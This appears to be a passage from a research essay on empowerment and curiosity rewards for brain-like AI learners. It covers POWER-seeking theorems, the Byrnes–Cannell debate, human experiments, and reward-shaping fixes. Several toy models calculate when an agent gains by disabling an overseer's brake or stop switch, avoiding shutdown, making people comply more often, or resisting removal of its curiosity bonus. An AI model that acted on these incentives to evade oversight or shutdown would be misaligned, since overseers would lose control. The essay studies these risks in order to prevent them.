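| Confined to part of the hall | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Free in the hall | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Free in a hall twice the size | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

A stopped agent has no empowerment but still has a POWER of 0.5, because being stopped suits some goals well. POWER also levels off sooner as the hall grows. Doubling the hall's size adds a third as much empowerment as escaping a permanent stop, but only about an eighth as much POWER.

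More importantly, empowerment can serve as a reward that the agent seeks directly, whereas POWER describes how useful a state would be to agents with various goals, none of which has to include having options. For example, an agent that gets its reward at position three of the hall will go there and stay, and it would give up access to the other seven positions for a slightly larger reward.

Turner and colleagues nevertheless prove that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. By "most" they mean at least half of the versions of any reward function made by swapping rewards between states. For example, suppose a very far-sighted agent can settle at any of the hall's eight positions or let the overseer stop it for good, and its goal gives each of these nine outcomes an independent random reward. Being stopped is the best outcome with probability 1/9. In the other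 8/9 of cases, the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that seeking POWER can be a detour. In a small example, one route keeps three final destinations within reach, while a more direct route leads to only two of them. The longer route has a POWER of 3/4 and the direct one 2/3, yet the direct route is best for two-thirds of goals. An agent that knows its goal can give up options, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment would take the longer route every time.

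Turner and colleagues consider POWER a better measure of control than empowerment. Empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples it has one value when that number is odd and another when it is even. It can also miss choices along the way, because the usual definition is based only on where the agent ends up. They acknowledge that a version based on whole paths might fix this.

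In their simplest forms, both measures are flawed because they count what an agent could do even if it has no idea how. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as within reach. Turner and colleagues make the same point about picking a winning lottery ticket, and propose a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final destinations with random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three destinations has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning, without taking anything from anyone.

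Philosophers disagree about how much these results predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the stronger claims that agents will pursue it or will go as far as disempowering humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that options can't always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. He thinks the idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

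An empowerment reward weakens both objections. If an agent wants only options, it has no competing values to limit its pursuit of them, although Thorstad's point applies again if empowerment is only one part of the reward. Tarsney's ranking problem also goes away, because the designer's choice of horizon and features gives every state a number. This makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict, but the predicted behaviour may be following people's instructions.

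### An order and a locked door

Suppose the overseer tells the agent to stand at position three of the hall but does nothing to enforce the order. The agent can still reach all eight positions, so its empowerment is 3 bits whether it obeys or wanders off. Empowerment depends on the moves available to the agent, not on the move it makes.

Obeying does reduce an agent's empowerment if the order sends it somewhere with fewer options, such as a cupboard, or if the overseer enforces the order by locking a door or fitting a brake. An agent maximising empowerment might therefore follow orders and still try to open the lock whenever it could. An overseer who checked only whether the agent obeyed wouldn't notice a problem.

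All this assumes that the program computes empowerment exactly. The variational estimate instead depends on what the agent does, and it falls when the agent's moves are predictable. Suppose the overseer orders the agent to one of the eight positions at random on each step, and the program uses the order when it calculates how predictable the move was. An obedient agent's moves are then completely predictable and earn 0 bits, while an agent that ignores the orders and moves at random earns 3 bits per step. A small change to the program, leaving the order out of that calculation, would let obedience earn 3 bits as well, so training would no longer favor disobedience.

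### When obedience keeps more options open

Taking orders can also bring an agent more options than it loses. Suppose the overseer keeps the hall locked and admits the agent only if it wears a working brake. The overseer applies the brake on one step in three, and the agent can't move on those steps. If it refuses the brake, nobody directs it, but it has only a cupboard with three positions:

| Agent | Calculation | Average empowerment (bits) |
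|---|---|---|
| Free, in the cupboard | log₂ 3 | 1.58 |
| Under the brake, in the hall | ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 | 2.00 |

An agent maximising empowerment accepts the brake, and would keep accepting it until the overseer applied it on more than 47% of steps. Similarly, a new employee who accepts a manager's instructions may get a budget, keys and help from colleagues, all of which they would lose by quitting. Cannell makes a related point about groups, where much of an agent's ability to influence the future depends on what other agents do.

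Giving up one option can even make others available. A car buyer who can prove that he can't pay more than $5,000 has fewer options than a buyer with $10,000, but he may well get the car for less. Similarly, people may allow an agent that can't remove its own brake into places where they wouldn't allow an agent that could.

But this kind of obedience is a bargain, and the agent would prefer to have the hall without the brake. If it could disable the brake unnoticed, it would have 3 bits per step. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the overseer responds to a failed attempt by sending the agent to the cupboard for good. Trying is worthwhile when

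3p + 1.58(1 − p) > 2

which means when p is greater than about 29%. The overseer's hold on the agent weakens as the agent gets better at disabling brakes, or finds its own way into the hall.

The calculation would be the same if an automatic timer applied the brake, because the formula has no term for who is in charge. Empowerment concerns what an agent can do, as does competence in Deci and Ryan's theory, which treats competence and autonomy as separate needs. A designer who rewards empowerment isn't, just by doing so, rewarding the agent for acting without orders.

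A designer can also remove some of the conflict by limiting what the reward covers, for example to the workshop lever, although the agent would still have a reason to resist having the lever locked. The conflict can also be prevented if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the only way from the hall to the switch is through a corridor with two positions, and the overseer stops the agent half the time in both places. The agent has 1.5 bits of empowerment on average in the hall and would have 0.5 bits in the corridor. If it compares only neighbouring states, it stays in the hall and never reaches the switch. An agent that plans further ahead will accept a few steps with lower empowerment to get there.

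### Influencing and being influenced

Autonomy also depends on how much other people affect what an agent does. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, David Abel and his co-workers propose measuring this by an agent's plasticity, which they define as the directed information from its observations to its actions, or roughly how much what it observes changes what it does. Agent and environment can trade places in the formula, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence over Bob equals Bob's openness to influence from her.

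Abel and his co-workers prove that a particular agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured over the same stretch of time, can't add up to more than a fixed limit. In the hall, where the agent has eight moves, the limit is 3 bits per step. Three agents that all reach it respond to orders very differently:

| What the agent does | Plasticity (bits per step) | Influence it exerts (bits per step) |
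|---|---|---|
| Goes to whichever of the eight positions the overseer calls out | 3 | 0 |
| Goes to the half of the hall the overseer calls out, and picks one of its four positions | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the overseer and picks any position | 0 | 3 |

The table assumes that the overseer and the agent each choose at random among the possibilities open to them. Its last column measures the influence each agent exerts with the policy it actually follows. The usual empowerment reward instead measures the most influence an agent could exert with any policy, which is 3 bits in all three rows. So the table doesn't show that an agent must resist orders to be empowered, nor does the theorem show that obedience lowers this reward.

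The limit also applies only to influence in both directions over the same period. Abel and colleagues note that an agent can alternate between being influenced and exerting influence. For example, it could take instructions in the morning and reshape a room in the afternoon. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light. At the other, the mouse controls the light completely but learns nothing about the coin. By walking back and forth, the mouse could learn about the coin at some times and control the light at others.

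Plasticity doesn't measure obedience, though. An agent that always went to the position opposite the one the overseer called out would have a plasticity of 3 bits. One that followed an overseer who always gave the same order would have a plasticity of 0, because an order that never varies carries no information. And an agent that takes no orders may have little influence. Abel and colleagues show that if an agent's actions don't affect its environment, the agent has no empowerment in it.

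Their measure also helps explain the error in Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation. Over several steps, replacing the backward probability with the policy turns the formula for empowerment into the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions. This quantity is plasticity, which measures how much the world influences the agent rather than the reverse.

### Seeking surprise and removing it

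Cannell describes an apparent contradiction between curiosity, which researchers often define as maximising surprise, and empowerment, which generally reduces it. Some researchers have built a single agent with one part that looks for surprises and another that tries to prevent them.

Empowerment favours states that are predictable to the agent but potentially unpredictable to everyone else, including an overseer. In the hall, the agent knows exactly where each of its moves will take it, but a bystander who doesn't know which move it will choose can face up to 3 bits of uncertainty about its next position. Kiefer notes a related tension between empowerment, which also favours a wide variety of possible observations, and active inference, in which agents try to keep their observations unsurprising.

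The description of curiosity is also too broad. An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks surprise, but one rewarded for information gain seeks only surprises it can learn from, and finds fewer of them as it learns. Cannell himself thinks curiosity and empowerment work together. An untrained agent can't find states with many options until it knows what its own actions do, so it explores first and takes control later. This works only if the agent expects exploring to lead to a better state than its current one.

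The two drives differ most in how an agent would treat people. Suppose the agent can ask someone to switch on a lamp, and the person never does so unasked. If the person complies with half of its requests, the agent has 0.32 bits of empowerment over the lamp, the same as over the unpractised lever, and if the person complies with nine in ten, it has 0.76 bits. An agent seeking empowerment therefore has a lasting reason to make the person comply more often, while an agent seeking information loses interest once it knows how often the person complies.

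### When the inference holds

An agent rewarded for its own options will resist direction if all of these conditions hold:

- It values options enough to outweigh its other goals. A small empowerment bonus on top of a large reward for finishing a task may not be enough to make resistance worthwhile.
- Direction reduces the reward it receives. With exact empowerment, this means that direction takes away outcomes that the designer has chosen to count, within the chosen horizon. With an estimate based on behaviour, predictable obedience may be enough to reduce the reward.
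- It expects to have more options by escaping direction than by accepting it, after allowing for the chance of failure and for anything the overseer would withdraw.
- Its model of the world includes the restriction and a way around it, and it plans far enough ahead to find that way.

An agent can meet all four conditions without objecting to being directed as such. It would choose the hall with its brake over the cupboard because the hall offers an extra 0.42 bits. An agent that wanted autonomy for its own sake would give up those bits and stay in the cupboard.

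## Which drives a brain-like learner needs

If a machine could learn well without an empowerment reward, its designer could avoid many of these problems by leaving the reward out. Jacob Cannell thinks human learning depends on a drive for empowerment, which suggests that a machine that learns like a brain would need one too. Steven Byrnes thinks people have no such drive and come to want options because options are useful. They argue mostly about infants, because adults have had years to learn that options are useful.

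### One drive or many

Both men describe the brain as a general learner guided by a reward function, but they disagree about how much the function contains. Cannell thinks infants learn by predicting what they will sense next, and that empowerment and the value of information guide where they look and how they move. He accepts that hunger and pain matter, but thinks they are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain.

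Cannell thinks the wish for social status grows out of the same drive. A baby learning to use its arm is trying to control the arm's position, which it can't observe directly. Its parents' beliefs are also hidden from it, and they have a huge effect on what happens to it. He argues that a general learning signal couldn't distinguish limb positions from beliefs, so a child that starts by controlling its limbs will go on to influence what its parents think.

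Byrnes answers Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, an essay that includes Cannell's replies. Byrnes grants that a clear-thinking person who set out to empower herself would do much of what people do anyway, such as stay healthy, make friends, learn skills, save money and keep up with gossip. But he objects that people also want sex and children, which can reduce their options. Cannell accepts that sex is an exception. Byrnes also objects that infants can't work out which actions will empower them.

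He thinks that evolution instead supplied many specific drives, which together approximate a drive for empowerment. For example, a fear of heights protects a child from injuries that would limit what they could do later, but the child is just afraid of the drop. Similarly, a hot-tempered person may benefit because others learn not to provoke them, even if the hot-tempered person has never thought about this advantage.

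People learn other desires from experience. Byrnes likes having money because he has used it to get other things he likes. In reinforcement learning terms, money has a high value for him although it isn't in his reward function.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than this may suggest. Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of informal code, and Cannell found that reasonable. Byrnes also agrees that many innate drives tend to empower people, but he doesn't think this explains much, since the drives equally tend to help people have descendants. Drives that only approximate such a goal can also fail in new surroundings. For example, someone on a glass floor at the top of a tower may be terrified even though they can't fall.

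### What an infant could work out

A newborn agent in the hall might not know what its eight moves do. If its model treats every move as equally likely to lead to any of the eight positions, its estimated empowerment is 0 bits. The estimate is also zero everywhere else, so an empowerment reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one room or movement to another. The estimate for the hall reaches 3 bits only after the agent has learned what each move does. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes a similar problem in artificial agents that maximise empowerment, which often assume a fixed model of the world and neglect how exploring might change it.

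Cannell can avoid this problem because he thinks curiosity is innate too. He also replies that estimates of empowerment always depend on what the learner knows, so a newborn would estimate only its control over its limbs and voice.

His reply works well for the immediate effects of movements but is less convincing for distant effects. An infant with eight possible movements has eight outcomes to learn for a single step, but more than a billion sequences for ten steps. It could try a small sample, but random movements would rarely reveal what leads to wealth or good standing. Byrnes gives the example of deciding in the morning whether to carry lock picks. In a city they might get him through a locked door or get him arrested, and on a remote mountain they would be useless weight. Whether they add to his options depends on where he will be that afternoon, which a newborn couldn't guess.

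The two also disagree about why newborn bats constantly flap their wings while newborn humans don't flap their arms. Neither can fly, so Byrnes doubts that a newborn bat could have discovered that flapping is empowering. Cannell thinks that an agent maximising its options would flap in a bat's body and flail in a baby's, because the limbs are built differently. But a bat too weak to fly gains little from flapping except control over its own wings, and Cannell doesn't show why flapping would give it more control than other movements. Byrnes's argument also has a gap, because he assumes that bats raised away from other bats would practise just as much but says he hasn't checked.

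Cannell also points out that children take a long time to learn to walk, which suggests that they are born with little of the skill. Byrnes replies that newborns make stepping movements long before they can support themselves. He also imagines two learners with identical bodies, one rewarded only for empowerment and the other also rewarded for standing up. The second would probably learn faster, so evolution would have had a reason to add the extra reward. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that evolution added it.

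### Where the predictions differ

An ordinary adult would behave in much the same way under either theory. The predictions differ when a behaviour appears before the learner could have discovered its benefits, or continues when it has none:

| Case | One general empowerment drive | Many specific drives |
|---|---|---|
| A predator the newborn has never met | Flight only after learning that it is dangerous | Flight at the first meeting, if its ancestors faced the same danger |
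| A skill that is useful only in adulthood | Practice if the skill gives some control now | Practice even if it gives none |
| Status that brings no influence | Interest fades with experience | Interest persists |
| Options that serve no other purpose | People want them | People are indifferent, except out of habit |

Byrnes notes that baby mice run from an approaching bird the first time they see one. Cannell accepts that this is innate and suggests that evolution built some knowledge directly into how the animals evaluate actions. This is reasonable, but each such exception leaves less behavior for a general empowerment drive to explain.

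Byrnes argues that if people wanted status only because it was useful, it would be hard to explain why some care about it much more than others, partly for genetic reasons. Cannell answers that genes could set the balance between curiosity and empowerment, so that some children are fascinated by the world and others by their rank in it. Heritability therefore doesn't settle whether people want status only for its usefulness. Byrnes also points out that people get angry at fictional characters, which gains them nothing, though he accepts that they might have learned too broad a rule.

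Byrnes and Cannell's disagreement about scenery is even harder to test. Byrnes suspects that people have an innate liking for certain kinds of landscape, triggered by a very simple calculation in the brainstem. Cannell thinks the value of information explains nearly all of human taste in scenery. They discussed a river that someone had seen from the same window for three years. Byrnes put the information value of the view at roughly zero, while Cannell thought the changing light and weather made it significant. People's taste in views won't settle the dispute unless the two can agree on how much information a view contains.

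### Information that changes nothing

Experiments can help to show whether people or animals want something for its own sake, and whether they were born wanting it. These questions are easy to confuse, but a person can learn to want something for its own sake. For example, someone who starts saving for a house may come to enjoy watching the balance grow and keep saving after buying the house.

The evidence that curiosity is both final and innate is fairly strong. Across many species, animals quickly turn towards new or surprising things and lose interest after a few exposures. Mice sniff in response to new sounds and lights as well as new smells. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) take the prevalence of such reactions as a sign that evolution hardwired them.

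Animals and people also choose to get information that can't earn them anything. In experiments where they receive the same food or money whatever they choose to find out, they still consistently choose to learn about unfamiliar facts or what reward is coming. People will risk a mild electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. They become less willing as the chance of a shock rises, so they weigh curiosity against other things they want.

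Brain recordings suggest that information has a value of its own. When monkeys gave up some of their reward to learn the result of a gamble early, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, signalled the size of the reward and the amount of information independently. Modirshanechi and colleagues discuss a preprint in which neurons in the lateral habenula, which connects to the brain's dopamine system, combined the two into a single value. Disturbing this area changed the monkeys' choices. In other experiments, dopamine neurons generally responded to unexpected rewards, but only some responded to novelty.

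Habit could explain part of this. Information is usually useful, so an animal might keep seeking it even when it isn't. Monkeys, for example, keep looking at cues about a reward even when the reward is certain. But habit doesn't easily explain why young animals start exploring so soon after birth.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue much more broadly that a single intrinsic objective must lie above all the drives. Otherwise, they say, something would have to choose between hunger and thirst, something else would have to direct that choice, and so on without end. But a reward function that adds up many terms doesn't need a higher objective, because each term's weight determines how much it counts. Modirshanechi and colleagues favour another arrangement that doesn't need one either. In their account, the brain learns separate policies for different rewards, such as food, sex and novelty, and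 the policies compete to determine what the animal does.

### Games that reward nothing

The best-known evidence for empowerment in people comes from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make up to 720 others, such as lava from fire and earth. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 players, who received no points or money.

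The researchers measured an element's empowerment by how many others a player could make with it. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. A combination's expected empowerment predicted which one the player chose better than how rarely the player had used its ingredients, with regression weights of 0.38 and 0.22. People were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with many uses.

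But a combination that fails can't lead to anything, so a player who only wants combinations to work will also seem to want empowerment. To separate the two, Brändle and colleagues compared successful combinations only with other successful ones, and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted choices, but with a weight of 0.08. They measured empowerment somewhat differently in that analysis, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller weight suggests that much of the original effect came from players expecting success.

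The researchers also tested two smaller versions of the game. In one, 97 people used recognisable elements, and the weight on empowerment was 0.30. In the other, 98 people played with the same underlying combinations, but with scrambled pictures and nonsense words for names. The weight there was −0.05, so the researchers found no sign of a drive for empowerment.

Byrnes could take this as support, because people who don't know what things are for can't tell which will be empowering. But Cannell would predict the same result, since he says people estimate empowerment from what they already know. The study also doesn't show that people want options for their own sake. Someone who enjoys discovering new elements has a good reason to make "human" first, and in the two smaller versions the researchers paid people for each new element.

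Children may play differently from adults. In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues compared the two groups in the same kind of game and describe the children as driven by uncertainty, whereas earlier work had found that adults followed an empowerment strategy. This fits the idea that people learn to look for options as they find out what things can do, although these children were much older than the infants Cannell and Byrnes disagree about.

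Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play *Crafter*, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a score. Players who achieved more tended to have more empowerment. However, the researchers calculated empowerment by adding up the influence a player had experienced in every state. Players who got further had more states to add, so some of the correlation probably comes from the method.

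The artificial agents in the same study are more informative. The researchers trained some of them for a million steps with a novelty reward based on random network distillation and no reward for empowerment, but these agents still ended up with more empowerment than the children. Curiosity can therefore give a learner control over its surroundings as a side effect, as Byrnes's theory requires. The adults did better than these agents on every measure of empowerment and exploration, which Lidayan and colleagues take as a sign that empowerment motivates people too. But the adults already knew what axes and water are for, while the agents had to learn the game from nothing.

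Lidayan and colleagues didn't train any agents on empowerment because computing it at that scale would have been too difficult. That difficulty somewhat supports Byrnes's doubts about infants, though a brain might use an approximation that is easier to compute.

### Valuing a choice

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado found more direct evidence that adults like having a choice. They scanned people's brains during a simple game in which a signal showed participants whether they would choose between two keys themselves or have a computer choose for them. Choosing for themselves didn't bring them more money on average, but expecting a choice still increased activity in parts of the brain that process reward, including the striatum.

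This suggests that people value choosing even when it brings nothing else, but doesn't show they were born that way. Money can also activate the brain's reward system, and nobody is born wanting money. The participants had spent their lives making decisions, and many of those decisions had probably served them better than someone else's would have.

The delegation experiment gives stronger evidence of a final desire, because its participants gave up money to keep making their own decisions. But they too were adults, and a habit formed over decades wouldn't disappear during one experiment. To find out whether the preference is innate, researchers would need to study very young children, or test whether it fades when making one's own decisions repeatedly brings no benefit.

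The evidence is therefore much better for an innate desire for information than for an innate desire for control. Byrnes's account fits this evidence well, but Cannell could still be right that infants have a simple drive to control their own bodies.

### Whether curiosity has to be built in

A machine might not need an innate drive to be curious, even if animals have one. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares separates three meanings of curiosity: something that people value for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave them, and the behaviour that helps them understand the world. He thinks that a capable AI will need the behaviour, which involves noticing what surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation. But it could do this because understanding helps with its other goals, without valuing curiosity.

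Soares compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid a truck, because it only has to realise that it can't deliver the coffee if the truck hits it. In the observatory with ten dials, an agent that needs one setting for an errand would read only that dial, whereas an agent rewarded for information would want to read them all.

One reader of the essay accepted that a superintelligent machine could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked "how do you get there?" To plan its own inquiry, the agent in the observatory has to know that dials carry information, how to read them and why the setting matters to its errand. It knows none of this when training begins, which is Byrnes's reason for building in curiosity from the start. Soares's argument doesn't contradict him, because it is about what a capable mind values, not how it became capable.

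Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, questions whether machines need the drive even at the start. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that curiosity helps only if the world contains something worth learning and the learner lives long enough, and remembers enough, to benefit. Many animals meet these conditions, but machines have other ways to learn. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, whereas a robot cat could receive a trained network on its first day and adapt to its new body within seconds or minutes.

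Branwen also suggests that a large group of robots could explore without any of them being curious. Suppose a charger is hidden at one of the hall's eight positions, and each of forty robots picks a position at random and searches only there. The chance that at least one robot finds the charger is more than 99%, and it can then share the location with the others. Each robot acts as if it were certain, and only the group explores. But Branwen imagines robots that follow a belief until they succeed or are destroyed, and that would be a dangerous way to find out what a harmful switch does.

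Adding more robots doesn't help much by itself when success requires a long sequence of actions. If random play finds the right moves about once in a trillion attempts, a million robots sharing everything they learned would still need about a million attempts each. A curiosity bonus can help in such cases, as it did in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Human data could also help, because a recording of one person completing the sequence can save the robots most of that search. Branwen points to GPT-4, a language model that learned a great deal by predicting text and had no built-in drive to explore or play. But the people who wrote that text had already done much of the exploring, often out of curiosity. A machine would still need a way to explore to discover anything nobody has recorded, although by then it may know enough to plan the search itself.

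Whether Branwen's argument applies to a brain-like AGI therefore depends on how the AGI starts learning. If it begins with a network trained on human data, or copied from an earlier machine, it may need little innate curiosity. The case for building in curiosity is much stronger if the AGI has to learn from scratch within its own lifetime, as a child does, because it starts without that knowledge.

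Curiosity alone may not be enough for a brain-like learner. Byrnes thinks the simplest reward function for a powerful brain-like AGI would combine curiosity with a drive to pay attention to people and their language. With only curiosity, the machine might spend its time studying the colours of pebbles, or internally running a simple program that generates endlessly complicated patterns. Cannell, however, expects a well-designed learning drive to direct itself towards the world and the people in it. Byrnes leaves empowerment off his list because he thinks a curious machine would learn for itself that having options is useful. Such a machine would probably still come to want money and computing time, because both would help it learn more.

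## Limiting or removing a learning drive

A designer who gives a learner a curiosity or empowerment bonus has to decide how much it should count. Programs usually multiply the bonus by a weight w and add it to the task's own reward:

total reward = task reward + w × bonus

According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods keep the weight on intrinsic reward fixed, and researchers tune it by hand. The weight matters for control because it determines how much task reward an agent will give up for its learning drive.

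### The break-even weight

Suppose the overseer pauses the agent in the hall half the time. Disabling the stop would raise the agent's average empowerment by 1.5 bits, but going to the switch would cost it 1 unit of task reward. If the agent counts only one step of extra empowerment, disabling the stop pays when

1.5w > 1

which means when w is greater than about 0.67. An agent that plans ahead needs a much smaller weight, because it loses the task reward once but gains 1.5 bits on every later step. With a discount factor γ, those gains add up to 1.5/(1 − γ) bits:

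| Discount factor | Bits gained by disabling the stop | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one step only) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 0.0067 |

Designers normally try several weights and keep the one that helps the agent most with its task, without considering a stop switch. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tried weights from 1 down to 0.000001 in small grid games, and the ones they kept spanned that whole range. None of their bonuses rewarded empowerment, so their weights aren't comparable with those in the table. Still, a weight that is good for learning could easily be above the break-even point.

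How often a program gives a bonus matters too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. For an overseer, that could mean a delayed shutdown. A single bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't add up in this way, though it can still change which route an agent prefers. Combining two rewards can also have unexpected effects. In *Motif* (2023), agents played the dungeon game *NetHack* for a reward based on an AI model's feedback. On one task, their behaviour stopped matching human intuition when the researchers added the game's own reward.

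### Fading the bonus out

The simplest remedy is to lower the bonus's weight as the agent learns. Leaving a bonus in place can hurt performance even when no overseer is involved. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), agents had to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal. In the smallest version, where agents could find the goal without help, those with a bonus for prediction error ended up doing slightly worse. The bonus helped with three or four rooms, but its advantage had almost disappeared with six. The agents kept earning the bonus by turning around, so they spent less time moving between rooms.

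Byrnes wants to be able to switch curiosity off for safety reasons. He imagines an AI that cares about a man in a burning house but is curious about how people behave when they are on fire, and feels torn about saving him. Byrnes would prefer an AI that looks for information only because it wants to save the man. People do something similar when they read a boring book because they need what's in it, despite their curiosity pulling them away. Soares also distinguishes between valuing curiosity for its own sake and using it as a means.

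In an online discussion, another participant objected that without curiosity the AI might never notice a fire hose nearby. Byrnes replied that a chess program doesn't need a built-in drive to protect its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad. Similarly, he argued, a sufficiently intelligent AI could notice that it was missing useful information and correct for this. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily the AI could learn this, since a chess program can lose its queen in millions of practice games, while an AI at a fire may have only one chance to find the hose. But it supports switching curiosity off only after the AI has learned when searching is worthwhile.

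A designer can schedule the weight to fall during training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PIES that reduces it to zero. Another method raises the weight when the agent needs to explore and lowers it when exploring helps less, but doesn't necessarily bring it to zero. If the weight on empowerment starts at 2 and halves at each stage of training, it falls below 0.67 after two stages. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, it takes nine stages to fall below 0.0067. An agent that disables the stop during the first eight stages has no particular reason to repair it in the ninth.

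Even after the bonus's weight is set to zero, the agent may keep desires it learned under the bonus. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains that a brain-like AGI would judge its plans with a learned value function rather than directly with its reward function. The two functions can rate the same plan differently. An addictive drug would score highly under a person's reward function, but many people avoid trying it because they don't want to become addicted. Some go further and change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An AI that had come to value learning might likewise try to stop its designer from removing the curiosity bonus.

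Experience can correct leftover desires, but only for things the agent still does. Suppose an agent has learned to assign a value of 3 to visiting the hall, the designer removes the bonus, and each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error. After ten visits, the value has dropped to about 1.05. If the agent never visits, it stays at 3. Byrnes points out that for some plans, such as the agent copying itself out of the laboratory, a correction after the event would come too late. The designer therefore has to keep training the agent for some time after removing the bonus, in situations where the old desire would show, because the agent keeps any desires left when training stops.

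### Potential-based shaping

Another approach keeps the bonus but makes its effects cancel out. A 1998 experiment showed why this is needed. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) presents a simplified version where every step gives a reward of −1 and every step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 1, and the cyclist can repeat them forever. If each backward step also subtracts 3, the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

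Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and pays when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

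[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so its choices can't change it. In a task that never ends, the other remaining term shrinks towards zero. Every course of action therefore receives the same total bonus, and the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

The designer could use the weight times the agent's empowerment as the potential. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the potential in the hall is 1.5 while the stop works and 3 once the agent has disabled it:

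| Shaping bonus | Stop left working | Stop disabled on the first step |
|---|---|---|
| First step | −0.015 | 1.47 |
| Each later step | −0.015 | −0.03 |
| Discounted total | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The totals are equal, so only the lost unit of task reward matters, and the agent leaves the stop alone. This holds for any weight, whereas with an ordinary empowerment bonus the break-even weight was 0.0067.

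The result holds only if the agent looks far enough ahead. If it looks only one step ahead, it counts the 1.47 gain but not the later penalties, and it disables the stop when w exceeds about 0.67. With w = 1, it leaves the stop alone only if it looks at least 41 steps ahead. A short planning horizon can therefore undo the protection that shaping was meant to give.

Shaping also can't remove incentives that come from the task. If disabling the stop added a unit of task reward instead of subtracting one, the agent would disable it with or without the bonus. And shaping needs a task reward that the designer would be happy for the agent to maximise, which a brain-like AGI might not have if its reward function consisted mostly of learning drives.

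### When shutdown ends an episode

Many training programs divide experience into episodes. If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing which state to end in. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential of every final state to zero solves this.

A permanent shutdown ends an episode. With exact empowerment as the potential, a stopped agent automatically has a potential of zero, but a learned potential might be wrong. If a neural network gave the stopped state a potential of −2, being stopped on the next step would reduce the agent's reward by 1.98 units, and the agent would give up almost that much task reward to avoid it. If the network gave that state a potential of +2, the agent would have a reason to get itself stopped.

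*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that when an agent learns the potential, designers have to explicitly set it to zero in final states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) instead allows other potentials in final states because this can speed up learning, even though it may change the best policy. Anyone using such a method would need to check separately how it treats shutdown.

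### Taking the bonus back later

Curiosity doesn't fit Ng's formula directly, because the bonus for a state depends on what the agent has already seen. Forbes and his co-workers solve this by giving the bonus as usual and subtracting it at the end of the episode, after increasing it to make up for discounting. For example, with γ = 0.99, if the agent receives a bonus of 2 ten steps before the end, they subtract 2.21. They subtract it late so that the agent follows the bonus for a while before learning that it makes no difference in the end.

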